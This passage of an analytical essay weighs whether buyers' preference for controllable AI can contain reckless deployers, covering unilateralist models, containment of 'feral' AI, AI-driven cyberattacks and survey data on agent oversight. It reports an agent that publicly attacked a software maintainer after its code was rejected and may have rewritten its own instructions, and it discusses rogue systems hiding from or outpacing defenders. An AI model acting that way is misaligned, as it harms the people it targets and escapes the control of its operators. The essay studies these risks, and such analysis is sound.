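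Armstrong names three situations where these protections are poor: small chances of extreme harm, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. He thought future AI, unlike the AI of 2016, would involve all three. His reply therefore offers some reassurance about the hundredth firm's purchasing agent, whose contracts pass through banks and courts, but very little about a pandemic weapon.

Another reply is that intelligent people would avoid this mistake. Suppose eleven firms each run a private test that correctly identifies whether a system is safe 75 per cent of the time, and that the odds before testing are even. If your test indicates that the system is safe, your decision makes a difference only if none of the other firms would deploy it. If they all simply follow their tests, the other ten tests must have indicated that it was unsafe. The chance that it is safe is then about one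 in 20,000, so an intelligent firm in your position would not deploy it.

But the others can reason in the same way. If they all hold back whatever their tests show, you learn nothing from their inaction and should go back to trusting your own test. The stable outcome is in between, with each firm that has a favourable test deploying at random about 20 per cent of the time. When the system is dangerous, the chance that somebody deploys it falls from 96 per cent to about 43 per cent. When it is safe, there is a 17 per cent chance that nobody deploys it. A majority vote would be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, whether the system is dangerous or safe.

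Bostrom and colleagues make a similar calculation for their own model, in which the true value is drawn from a bell curve around zero. Each firm should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two firms, or above 1 when there are four. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that if identical firms adopt the best shared threshold, no firm can improve the result by departing from it alone, so well-meaning firms need no enforcement to follow it.

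The proof requires all the deployers to want the same thing, though. A shielded firm has less reason to care whether the ninety-nine others stayed out because they saw a danger to the public. It may even welcome their caution, which leaves it with less competition. Inferring danger from others' inaction therefore helps with mistaken deployers but does much less to restrain shielded or malicious ones.

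Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do these calculations reliably. They suggest following the law, holding a vote, or acting only if you think most of those who could act would approve. Letting the tallest person decide would also work in principle, because one person's errors are no more likely to favour action than inaction. American microbiologists made something like a collective decision in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The pause lasted until they agreed on safety guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

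Deference can also do harm. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone does much more good than harm in most areas. It also argues that where caution really matters, as with weapons technology, people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. This is a reasonable criticism of a general rule against acting alone, but it barely weakens the claim that one deployer can do the harm, because that deployer doesn't have to be an altruist.

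### Opening the wrong box

Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *It Only Takes One*, tested how people behave when any one member of a group can impose a risky outcome on everyone. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 people, plus three supplementary studies with 847. In some, participants including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to imagined scenarios. In others, members of the public played games for money. Everybody in a group had the same goal but different information.

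Participants acted too often. Many imposed the outcome when their own information made it look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might have known more. But people also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes refused to act even when acting looked like a good idea. The tendency to act too often was usually stronger, but fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

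Kunal Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, simulated one of the games. A prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens A unless at least one member chooses B, in which case everyone gets B. Each member receives a private hint, stated to be 51 to 100 per cent reliable, and decides in advance how reliable a hint for B must be before they act on it. Baldava fitted simple formulas to the thresholds that Lewis and colleagues reported. The table gives those thresholds for a one-cent prize, along with the calculated frequency with which a group would open B when the prize was in A.

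| Group size | Typical threshold | Best threshold | Wrongly opens B, typical | Wrongly opens B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% | 17% | 18% |
| 10 | 76% | 90% | 46% | 10% |
| 40 | 77% | 96% | 90% | 5% |

Groups of three do almost exactly the right thing, but groups of forty, which need to be much more cautious, hardly change. A prize of one dollar raises the typical threshold by about four points, which makes a group of three slightly too cautious but is far too little for a group of forty. The calculation also assumes that everybody uses the typical threshold, but real players varied widely, which would make the errors even more common.

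Opening a box for a dollar is very different from deploying a dangerous AI system, and the AI researchers and policymakers were answering about imagined cases. Still, the pattern suggests that a few laboratories with uniquely powerful systems might restrain themselves more than the model predicts, if they know what is at stake. It gives less reason to expect restraint from thousands of deployers who each feel that the decision isn't really theirs.

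### How much damage one deployment can do

All these models and experiments concern whether somebody will act. Bostrom and colleagues give the action a value and assume that it takes effect once anybody carries it out. The assumption is about right for publishing a weapon design, because a second publication adds little to the first. It is wrong for running an unsupervised purchasing agent, because the damage depends on how much money the agent can spend and what it can access, and a second firm running one causes further damage.

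If damage is roughly proportional to a deployer's resources, a firm with one per cent of the market can do only about one per cent of the possible harm. One deployer is therefore enough only if the damage can grow far out of proportion to its resources. This could happen if whatever causes the harm reproduces, as the rabbits Thomas Austin released in Australia did, or if the system controls something many other people depend on, such as a power grid or a military command network.

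The chance that a reckless deployment causes a catastrophe before somebody stops it matters as much as the number of reckless deployers. If the chance is one in ten, seven independent deployments are enough to make a catastrophe more likely than not, and it would be foolish to take comfort from what most customers want. If it is one in ten thousand, the same risk takes about 7,000 deployments. No single deployer is decisive in that case, and the number of reckless deployers the market produces matters a great deal.

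## The case that a reckless minority can be contained

The obedient systems that everyone else runs are the obvious defense against a reckless deployment, and they should be more numerous and better funded. Boudry expects docile AI to hunt down feral AI, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun expects much the same to happen to rogue AI in general.

### Antivirus software, spam filters and parasites

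Boudry considers the computer virus the closest analogue to feral AI. A hacker who writes a new virus has a head start because defenders don't yet recognise it, and some viruses rewrite their own code to evade antivirus software. But defenders catch up long before the virus has reached every computer, and decades of such attacks have not led to a truly catastrophic outcome.

In the podcast interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted a contest of "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He expects AI to improve gradually and in many places at once, so no rogue system would face a defenceless world. He said other people reproduced AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, within three months, even with little detail about how it worked. He also said an AI that tried to manipulate you would first have to get past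 your own AI assistant, which would filter out its messages like spam, into a folder you never see.

A spam filter can miss one message in a thousand and still be good, because a spam email wastes only a few seconds, but that error rate would be terrible if each missed message could start a war. The history of antivirus software is more reassuring, but it is mostly a history of defending against viruses that people wrote, at human speed. If new methods really spread within three months, they will reach reckless deployers as well as the police, unless something prevents those deployers from getting capable systems.

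Boudry also argues from biology, where parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, predators seldom kill off all their prey, and viruses often become less lethal as they evolve. He gives one exception, our ancestors, who wiped out several species of large animal. But he argues that those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI.

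This is evidence against extinction but not against lesser disasters such as COVID-19, which killed millions of people without coming close to wiping out humanity. A parasite that kills its last host also dies, but this limit applies to AI only while it needs people to run power stations and replace broken hardware.

One reader supported Boudry's argument in a comment on his essay, noting that feral dogs may be more aggressive than pets but still wag their tails, because they descend from animals that people bred. AI that escaped by accident might likewise keep much of its docility. That wouldn't help against a system that somebody had trained to attack.

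### What antibiotics do to bacteria

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think hunting feral AI could make it harder to kill. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that any attempt to control an evolving system, "unless 100% efficient", favours whatever can get round the control. Heavy use of antibiotics favours resistant bacteria in the same way.

Suppose a million copies of a feral system are running, and a hundred of them happen to be good at hiding. Defenders run a sweep that deletes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies but only half of the hidden ones, leaving about 1,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. A second sweep leaves one ordinary copy and 25 hidden ones. If those 26 multiply, almost all of the new copies will be able to hide.

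The defenders don't need a perfect sweep, though. If each sweep deletes a fraction *k* of the copies, and each survivor turns into *R* copies before the next sweep, the population shrinks whenever

*R*(1 − *k*) < 1

Each sweep catches only half of the hidden copies, but even these will die out if their number less than doubles between sweeps. Vaccinators eradicated smallpox without reaching everybody. Requiring containment to be "100% efficient" is therefore too strict, although Boudry himself points out that smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated.

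Boudry accepts the argument about resistance and concludes that feral AI would probably be very hard to stamp out. But he denies that this means defeat, and expects an arms race in which attackers and defenders keep adapting and neither wins for good.

In terms of the sweeps, he is betting that defenders will find a new way to spot the hidden copies before they multiply much. Defenders have one advantage over doctors, since a software update can go out in a day while a new antibiotic takes years to develop. But a capable AI system may also have an advantage over bacteria, since it might write the change it needs to stay hidden.

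### If the attacker improves faster

Boudry allows one exception, in which a rogue system with a slight edge might improve itself so quickly that it wins permanently before anyone can respond. He finds this very implausible, because nothing similar happens in other kinds of evolution.

Whether the defenders stay ahead depends on the difference in pace between the two sides. Suppose the defenders start out 99 times as capable as the rogue system. If both sides double their capability every month, the defenders keep that lead forever. If the rogue system doubles every week and the defenders every four weeks, the rogue system catches up in about nine weeks.

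Supervision could create such a difference. A careful firm's managers test and approve each update to their defensive AI, while the rogue system installs its own updates at once. The introductory article *Why can't we just use a friendly AI to stop bad AIs?* lists this kind of handicap, called an alignment tax, among the reasons defenders could lose their lead. More fundamentally, it adds that people must first learn to make a defensive AI reliably good.

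Müller and colleagues reply to Boudry that any guess about the timescale deserves only "restrained confidence", because AI companies reveal little about their work and progress can speed up further progress. That is fair, but it also counts against confident predictions of a fast takeover.

Boudry's exception also covers only threats to humanity's existence, but a reckless deployer could cause a catastrophe well short of extinction with a system that never improves.

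### How far 99 per cent of the computing power goes

Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power. A gang controls one unit and everyone else controls the other 99, but most people will be using their share for something other than security. If they spend one per cent of it on security, they bring 0.99 units to the contest, slightly less than the gang's one.

*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a half-joking Facebook post in which LeCun made the opposite argument. If somebody built a malevolent general AI, he wrote, we could build a narrow one whose only purpose was to destroy it. Given equal computing power, the narrow AI would win, because the malevolent one would have to use some of its resources to take over the world. Both arguments favour whichever side concentrates its effort, which may be easier for a small attacker than for a large, busy economy.

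The gang can also choose its target. If the defenders spread all 99 units evenly over a thousand targets, each target gets about a tenth of a unit. The gang can aim its whole unit at one of them and outmatch the local defence ten to one. Software defenders partly avoid this problem because they can share a single repair. But the gang can also choose the kind of attack, including one that computing power does little to stop.

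It also matters how long the attack goes unnoticed and whether anyone can undo the damage. The following example uses invented figures to compare two attacks by the same gang.

Each attack starts with *N*₀ victims, and the number of victims doubles every *g* days. Defenders notice after *d* days. They then need *W* units of computing work to design a remedy, which takes *W*/*C* days if they have *C* units of computing power. Putting the remedy in place takes another *r* days. By then the number of victims is

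*N*₀ × 2ᵏ, where *k* = (*d* + *W*/*C* + *r*)/*g*

| | Computer worm | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|
| First victims | 100 computers | 100 people |
| Time to double | 1 day | 7 days |
| Time before anyone notices | 3 days | 30 days |
| Time to design a remedy, with 99 units | 1 day | 1 day |
| Time to put the remedy in place | 2 days | 100 days |
| Victims by the end | 6,400 | 43 million |

The defenders win the cyber contest because of their computing power. With only one unit, they would have needed 99 days to design the fix, and the worm would have reached every vulnerable computer long before then. As it is, the owners of 6,400 machines have to restore their files from backups.

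The disease spreads seven times more slowly and does far more damage. The defenders design a vaccine in a day, but must then test, manufacture and administer it. Unlimited computing power would save only that one day and still leave about 39 million people infected. Cutting the 100 days to 50 would reduce the total to about 300,000. If the disease kills one in ten of the 43 million people infected, 4.3 million die. The calculation leaves out quarantine, which could slow the spread considerably but depends mainly on people staying apart rather than on computing power.

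The defenders could also lose the cyber contest. If the worm spread unnoticed for three weeks, it would reach about 210 million computers. Some of those might run hospitals or power stations, where the harm would be harder to undo.

Boudry argues that nobody before 2020 could have mapped every route by which a new disease might reach humans, and that many epidemiologists were more worried about influenza than coronaviruses. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AIs will cause trouble. If so, defenders will often discover a new threat only after it does damage, and this delay makes the arms race he describes more dangerous.

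Better records could shorten the delay. Rana and Singh want developers of powerful agents to keep a history of each system's instructions, memory and tools, log its riskiest actions independently, and sign every version so they can revoke it. These measures would help trace an agent that escaped from a careful firm, but a gang presumably wouldn't keep the records.

The two sides are closer on irreversible harm. Müller and colleagues appeal to the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry is wary of general appeals to precaution but takes a narrower version seriously for risks that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

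### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence so far on whether AI helps defenders or attackers more. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that attackers were already exploiting flaws within days of their disclosure and that AI would almost certainly shorten that time further. It also expected AI to make intrusions more frequent and more intense.

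Since then, AI has helped defenders find a great many flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, although Horne warned that one might come within months. This fits Boudry's view fairly well.

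But a fix protects only those who install it, and installing it can break things. In October 2026 security officials issued urgent warnings about flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the rush to install the fixes caused some limited outages and delays. On 17 November a classified network at the US National Security Agency went offline. The agency said it happened during routine maintenance, while the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the PHP fixes.

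Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple had outages in the same month. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The month's outages therefore provide little evidence of what attackers can do with AI. If Clayton is right, though, the NSA's outage is an example of the disruption that hurried patching can cause.

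Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google had found an AI tool designed to analyse security fixes and turn them into attacks. An attacker with such a tool can wait for defenders to find a flaw, then attack anyone who is slow to update. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor whom Grantham-Philips and colleagues interviewed, thinks AI is still somewhat better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them.

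Defenders are trying to close this gap. The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026) describes Shirudo, a free tool that uses AI-written shields to block attacks on Linux computers without taking the computers offline. The UK AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* also promotes using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats.

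By late November AI agents were attacking organisations in quick succession. An NCSC post quoted in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) reports that some attacks took services offline and others gave the attackers a foothold. The agents used common tools and exploited known kinds of weakness, but the attacks were faster and more persistent than before. They were also cheap to run, using openly available models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In December the NCSC told all organisations, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), that progress in AI has changed the risks they face.

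In terms of the worked example, AI has greatly shortened the time it takes to find a flaw, but people still take a long time to apply the remedy. Defenders who update quickly have probably gained from this, while slower ones have become easier targets. In its forecast to 2028, which Whitehouse also quotes, the NCSC says many systems will almost certainly remain vulnerable to AI tools. It also expects attackers to worry less about losing access to a system, because gaining access to another will take almost no effort. LeCun's AI police would then have trouble deterring attackers, even if they caught most intruders.

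If attackers and defenders have similar tools, the advantage may depend on what people can still add. RUSI, a British defence think tank, lists niche skills, operations that combine hacking with physical systems, and insiders. A large, well-funded defender can hire more specialists than a gang can, but the gang may need only one employee willing to give it access.

People direct both sides in all these contests. Experiments have shown that current models can copy themselves to other computers, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 doesn't show how well defenders would cope with a population of models that kept copying itself and changing.

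There is much less evidence about biology. LeCun argued in his podcast interview that language models gave people trying to make biological weapons little help beyond what a search engine and a library provide, and that the practical work was much harder than people think. If that is still true, the gang in the example might never produce its disease. But AI now does more than supply information. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AI coding agents could help people get round safeguards by modifying or building harmful biological AI tools.

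As one existing defence, companies that make DNA to order check requests against lists of dangerous organisms and toxins. The main US list has only 63 entries, and adding export controls brings the total to about 150, according to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. CSIS expects such screening to miss AI-generated sequences that match nothing on the lists. Antivirus companies also miss new computer viruses at first, but they can usually add them to their lists after the first few infections, without anyone having died.

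## How much buyers differ in the restraint they want

Reckless deployers are easier to contain if there are few of them. People who argue that buyers select for obedient AI assume that nearly all buyers want control, while those who object assume that some don't. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that buyers differ a great deal, but mostly in how closely they want to watch an agent while it works.

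People can want a less restrained system for different reasons. A novelist who is tired of refusals wants the model to do more of what she asks. A programmer who switches off approval requests wants to stop checking every step. Only demand for an agent that carries on after an order to stop would work directly against selection for obedience, and neither of them wants such an agent.

### Approving everything

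The best data come from coding agents, which write and run programs on the user's computer. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked for approval of its actions by default, but users could turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

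Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. (A turn is the agent's work between the user's messages.) Anthropic concludes that people gradually stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but few of the common reasons for interrupting had much to do with danger. In 32 per cent of interruptions the user wanted to add technical context or correct something, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have liked autonomy from the start, and more cautious people may have stopped using the product.

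By the summer, users approved 97 per cent of the requests they saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A quarter of sessions could come from a much smaller share of users. If one user in ten runs 30 unsupervised sessions a week and everyone else runs ten supervised ones, that tenth accounts for 25 per cent of all sessions. But Anthropic also counted users, and 62 per cent had at some point either switched approvals off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

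An approval rate of 97 per cent could mean that nearly all the requests were harmless. To find out, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 testers each received one plainly dangerous command among their ordinary requests. Only 13.6 per cent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them careless, but the decline suggests that repetition makes people less attentive.

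Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which it calls auto mode. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. By the published counts, 110 of the 1,053 commands would have got past both the tester and the check. Since mid-August, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans, except where the customer had already chosen something else.

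An agent in auto mode has less human oversight than most users accepted at first, so it counts as less restrained, even though the automated check stops far more dangerous commands than the testers did. The change also makes it harder to infer buyers' preferences from their behavior, because when a developer changes the default, the level of oversight changes for many customers who may never have formed a preference.

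### Asking to be asked

People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, about a fifth said they approved requests by default, and 22.4 per cent said they refused to give blanket permission.

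The same survey shows that people's caution depends on what the agent can do and where it runs, so sorting them into cautious and reckless is misleading. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrator access to the computer, and 61.7 per cent would never give it sensitive data. Yet 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant permission if the agent could only read files, and 82.2 per cent if it worked in an isolated environment. A programmer might therefore approve everything on an isolated test machine and nothing on the company's servers. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online forums, so these percentages may not hold for programmers in general.

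*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, August 2026) compares what people ask for with what they then allow. In the experiment, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the user's instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Before the day began, 35 participants set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information.

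The people who set rules for the assistant chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Their rules were mostly cautious, but when the assistant asked about actions nobody had requested, they approved 133 out of 199. It asked 23 people for permission to read their private messages, and 17 agreed. Including the few actions that ran automatically, the assistant carried out 60 per cent of its unrequested actions. People in another group, who set no rules and had to judge every action, approved 40 per cent.

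The experiment shows that a person can sincerely ask for control and then use very little of it. Participants reported feeling firmly in control with all three of Yan's designs. The experiment doesn't reveal a hidden preference for recklessness, since the money and mail weren't real and some participants may have been pleased to get the lounge pass.

The products also limit what people can choose. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended to offer only one alternative to constant permission requests, letting an AI safeguard decide, and that users couldn't always control the safeguard. Someone who turns off the requests may have preferred something in between. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

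Much of the loosening among individual users therefore looks like fatigue or misplaced confidence. Such users can still do damage, but better design might change their behaviour, unlike that of someone who understands the risk and wants to take it.

### What firms will put up with

In the third quarter of 2025, 61 per cent of the leaders surveyed by KPMG (2025) said they weren't yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight, up from 45 per cent a quarter earlier. The sample was 130 leaders of US organisations with revenues of at least $1 billion, according to CIO Dive. Product chiefs seem to have become less cautious soon afterwards. According to PYMNTS (2026), the share who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 per cent in August 2025 to 63.3 per cent in November. Because these answers changed so quickly, they probably don't reflect a settled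 taste for risk.

Lichtenberg (2025), in *HBR: Only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents to handle core business processes*, reports a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders. Six per cent fully trusted agents with core processes, 43 per cent trusted them only with limited or routine tasks, and 39 per cent kept them to supervised or less important work. Amazon's cloud business and a company that sells automation software sponsored the survey.

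Other companies with something to sell have found much more enthusiasm. *Enterprise AI Agent Adoption Hinges on Guardrails, Caylent Finds* (Millares, 2026) describes a survey by the cloud services company Caylent in which 98 per cent of enterprise leaders would let agents change live systems on their own, given the right safeguards. Almost any leader could agree to this, because each decides which safeguards are right. A survey by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, found that people verify 69 per cent of the decisions that companies' agents make.

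Depending on the question, the permissive share of buyers can be tiny or a majority:

| Source | People or systems covered | What counts as permissive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg | 603 leaders, July 2025 | Fully trusting agents with core processes | 6% |
| Dynatrace | Companies using agents | Relying only on fully autonomous agents | 13% |
| Salerno and colleagues | 107 software practitioners, 2026 | Approving requests by default | 21% |
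| Anthropic | Interactive Claude Code sessions, 2026 | Starting with approvals switched off | 25% |
| Millares | Enterprise leaders, 2026 | Already running agents autonomously in live systems | 59.5% |

These figures can't be placed on one scale. A bank that lets an agent restart a crashed server at night runs an agent autonomously in a live system, but it may also forbid the agent to touch customers' accounts.

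*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is more informative because it studied what firms had built. It surveyed the builders of 86 agent systems in use or on trial, and interviewed 20 teams. Of the 60 systems with data on this, 68 per cent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47 per cent took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 teams gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks. One agent, for example, always looked up a patient's insurance cover, reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, and then identified risks.

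Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore without constraints, and only in a sealed-off environment. The team tested the results rigorously before using them. Because it had replaced step-by-step supervision with containment, its deployment was far from the most reckless in the group, even though its system was the most autonomous.

The builders said they were this cautious because their agents weren't reliable enough. Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, when teams were using models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and agents have improved greatly since. If firms supervise agents because agents make mistakes, they will want less supervision as mistakes become rarer. Anthropic saw this among its own staff between August and December 2025, when Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled and their average number of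 interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026) surveyed 501 US leaders whose organisations were at least trying out agents. Sixty-one per cent expected most agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them, but 70 per cent didn't feel they could trust and govern agents. Another Deloitte survey found that about 80 per cent of organisations lacked mature controls, such as clear rules about which decisions need a person's approval. Many firms may end up with agents that have less restraint than their leaders would choose, because adopting an agent is quicker than working out how to supervise it.

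That counts against the view that demand for human approval will last, but much less against the claim that buyers select for obedience. A firm that stops checking its agent's work because the agent has become reliable is rewarding an agent that, as far as the firm can tell, does as it's told.

### The agent that attacked a developer

On 12 February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used software library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software that Summer Yue had connected to her email. Later that day, after researching Shambaugh's past work, it published a long personal attack accusing him of "gatekeeping", or unfairly keeping others out.

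Rathbun's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's blog, The Shamblog, reproduces their account. The operator called the project "a social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told Rathbun to find bugs, submit fixes, manage its own schedule and write a blog, so that they could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually told it to reply without asking them. They described their supervision as minimal, with replies of five to ten words.

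The agent's personality came from a short text file in plain English. Its instructions were to hold strong opinions, push back when necessary, and not let humans or other AI systems intimidate it. The agent was also not to be obnoxious or leak private information, but everything else was allowed. The file contained no request to attack anyone and none of the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training. But the agent was also invited to rewrite the file. The operator said they didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written them.

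The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. Shambaugh gives a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without being told to, 20 per cent that the operator directed it, and 5 per cent that a person was posing as an AI. The agent worked for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them, which supports the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, published no complete logs and could have invented the whole account. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* criticises some of the coverage as too credulous.

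After people objected, the operator told the agent to act more professionally. The agent published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the operator kept the agent running for six days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the agent's account then went quiet. He thinks the operator was probably too interested in the experiment to end it sooner.

An IEEE Spectrum article made the case widely known as blackmail. Its opening appears in AInauten's *An AI Agent Blackmailed a Developer. Now What?* Müller and colleagues cite the article when they argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people. The case is weak evidence for that claim, because the agent attacked Shambaugh openly under its usual name. By his account, it tried to shame him into accepting the code and did not threaten to reveal a secret.

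It is better evidence about deployers. The operator wanted less work and an entertaining experiment, and nothing suggests that they wanted an agent they couldn't stop. They protected themselves by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so that it couldn't leak their personal data, and by staying anonymous while it dealt with strangers in public. This is a small example of the shielded deployer, who guards against their own losses but takes few precautions against other people's.

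It is unclear how many people run agents this way. OpenClaw is popular, and one user told an OpenClaw agent to build Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Moltbook had more than 1.5 million registered agents within a week. But one person can register many agents, and an early study that Shambaugh cites estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook.

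### Criminal customers

Criminals have the clearest reason to want fewer refusals. *This Hacker Let His Rogue AI Program Do All the Work* (Charles, October 2026) reported that a Chinese hacker had used autonomous agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies with minimal effort. If the report is right, the word "rogue" is misleading, because the agents were highly obedient and had hardly any restraint.

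The groups in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report also handed much of the work to AI, but people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Criminals therefore seem to differ, as firms do, in how much they supervise their AI agents.

Reports like these show that criminal demand exists but are a poor guide to its size. A developer can report only the criminals it catches using its own models, so people who run models on their own computers don't appear in its records. If it reports twice as many cases as last year, criminal use may have doubled or its detection may have improved.

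Download counts for models altered to refuse less show that people want fewer refusals, but plenty of people who aren't criminals want that too. One enthusiast can also download the same model many times.

Anthropic met a similar problem when it examined 998,481 actions that agents had taken through its public service for software developers. It had Claude rate each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The group with the highest average risk involved hiding code in ordinary-looking software to steal access keys. It scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. But Anthropic believes many of these actions were security tests, which it often can't distinguish from real theft.

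The rest of the sample was mostly low-risk. About 80 per cent of the actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved. Only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Actions that combined high risk with high autonomy were rare but did occur.

### Armies and their suppliers

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The government then told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems.

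The department objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do with a tool they had bought. It said it had no interest in either of the uses that Anthropic wanted to rule out, so this wasn't clearly a powerful customer demanding uncontrolled AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That is a concern about whether the army would be in control of the weapons.

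The dispute therefore fits Cowen's view in Marginal Revolution that armed forces prize obedience. To a general, a model that refuses a lawful order because of its supplier's rules is disobedient. An army that selects against such refusals selects both for obedience and against restraint. "Any lawful purpose" also limits a government less than it limits a company, because governments can change the law or interpret it in secret.

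The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it didn't ban fully autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. Certain weapons needed approval from senior officials before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense could waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

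Such a waiver is most tempting to a country that is losing a war. Peacetime rules and contract disputes can show that an army would like a weapon that does exactly as ordered, but they reveal much less about how much reliability it would give up to avoid defeat. The United States also debates these matters unusually openly, and the preferences of more secretive governments are even harder to judge.

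### The deployers no survey reaches

All these figures describe fairly ordinary buyers, but the objection is about the most extreme ones. Two populations can give identical survey results and still contain very different numbers of people willing to take an enormous risk.

We can measure each deployer's appetite for risk by the largest yearly chance of a serious accident that they would accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all deployers would accept more than 1 in 10,000, and 6 per cent would accept more than 1 in 1,000. At least two standard curves fit these numbers: a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and a power law, in which the number of willing deployers falls by the same factor every time the risk rises tenfold. The table shows how many deployers out of a million would accept each level of risk.

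| Yearly risk of a serious accident | Bell curve | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| More than 1 in 1,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| More than 1 in 100 | 940 | 7,200 |
| More than 1 in 10 | 1 or 2 | 860 |

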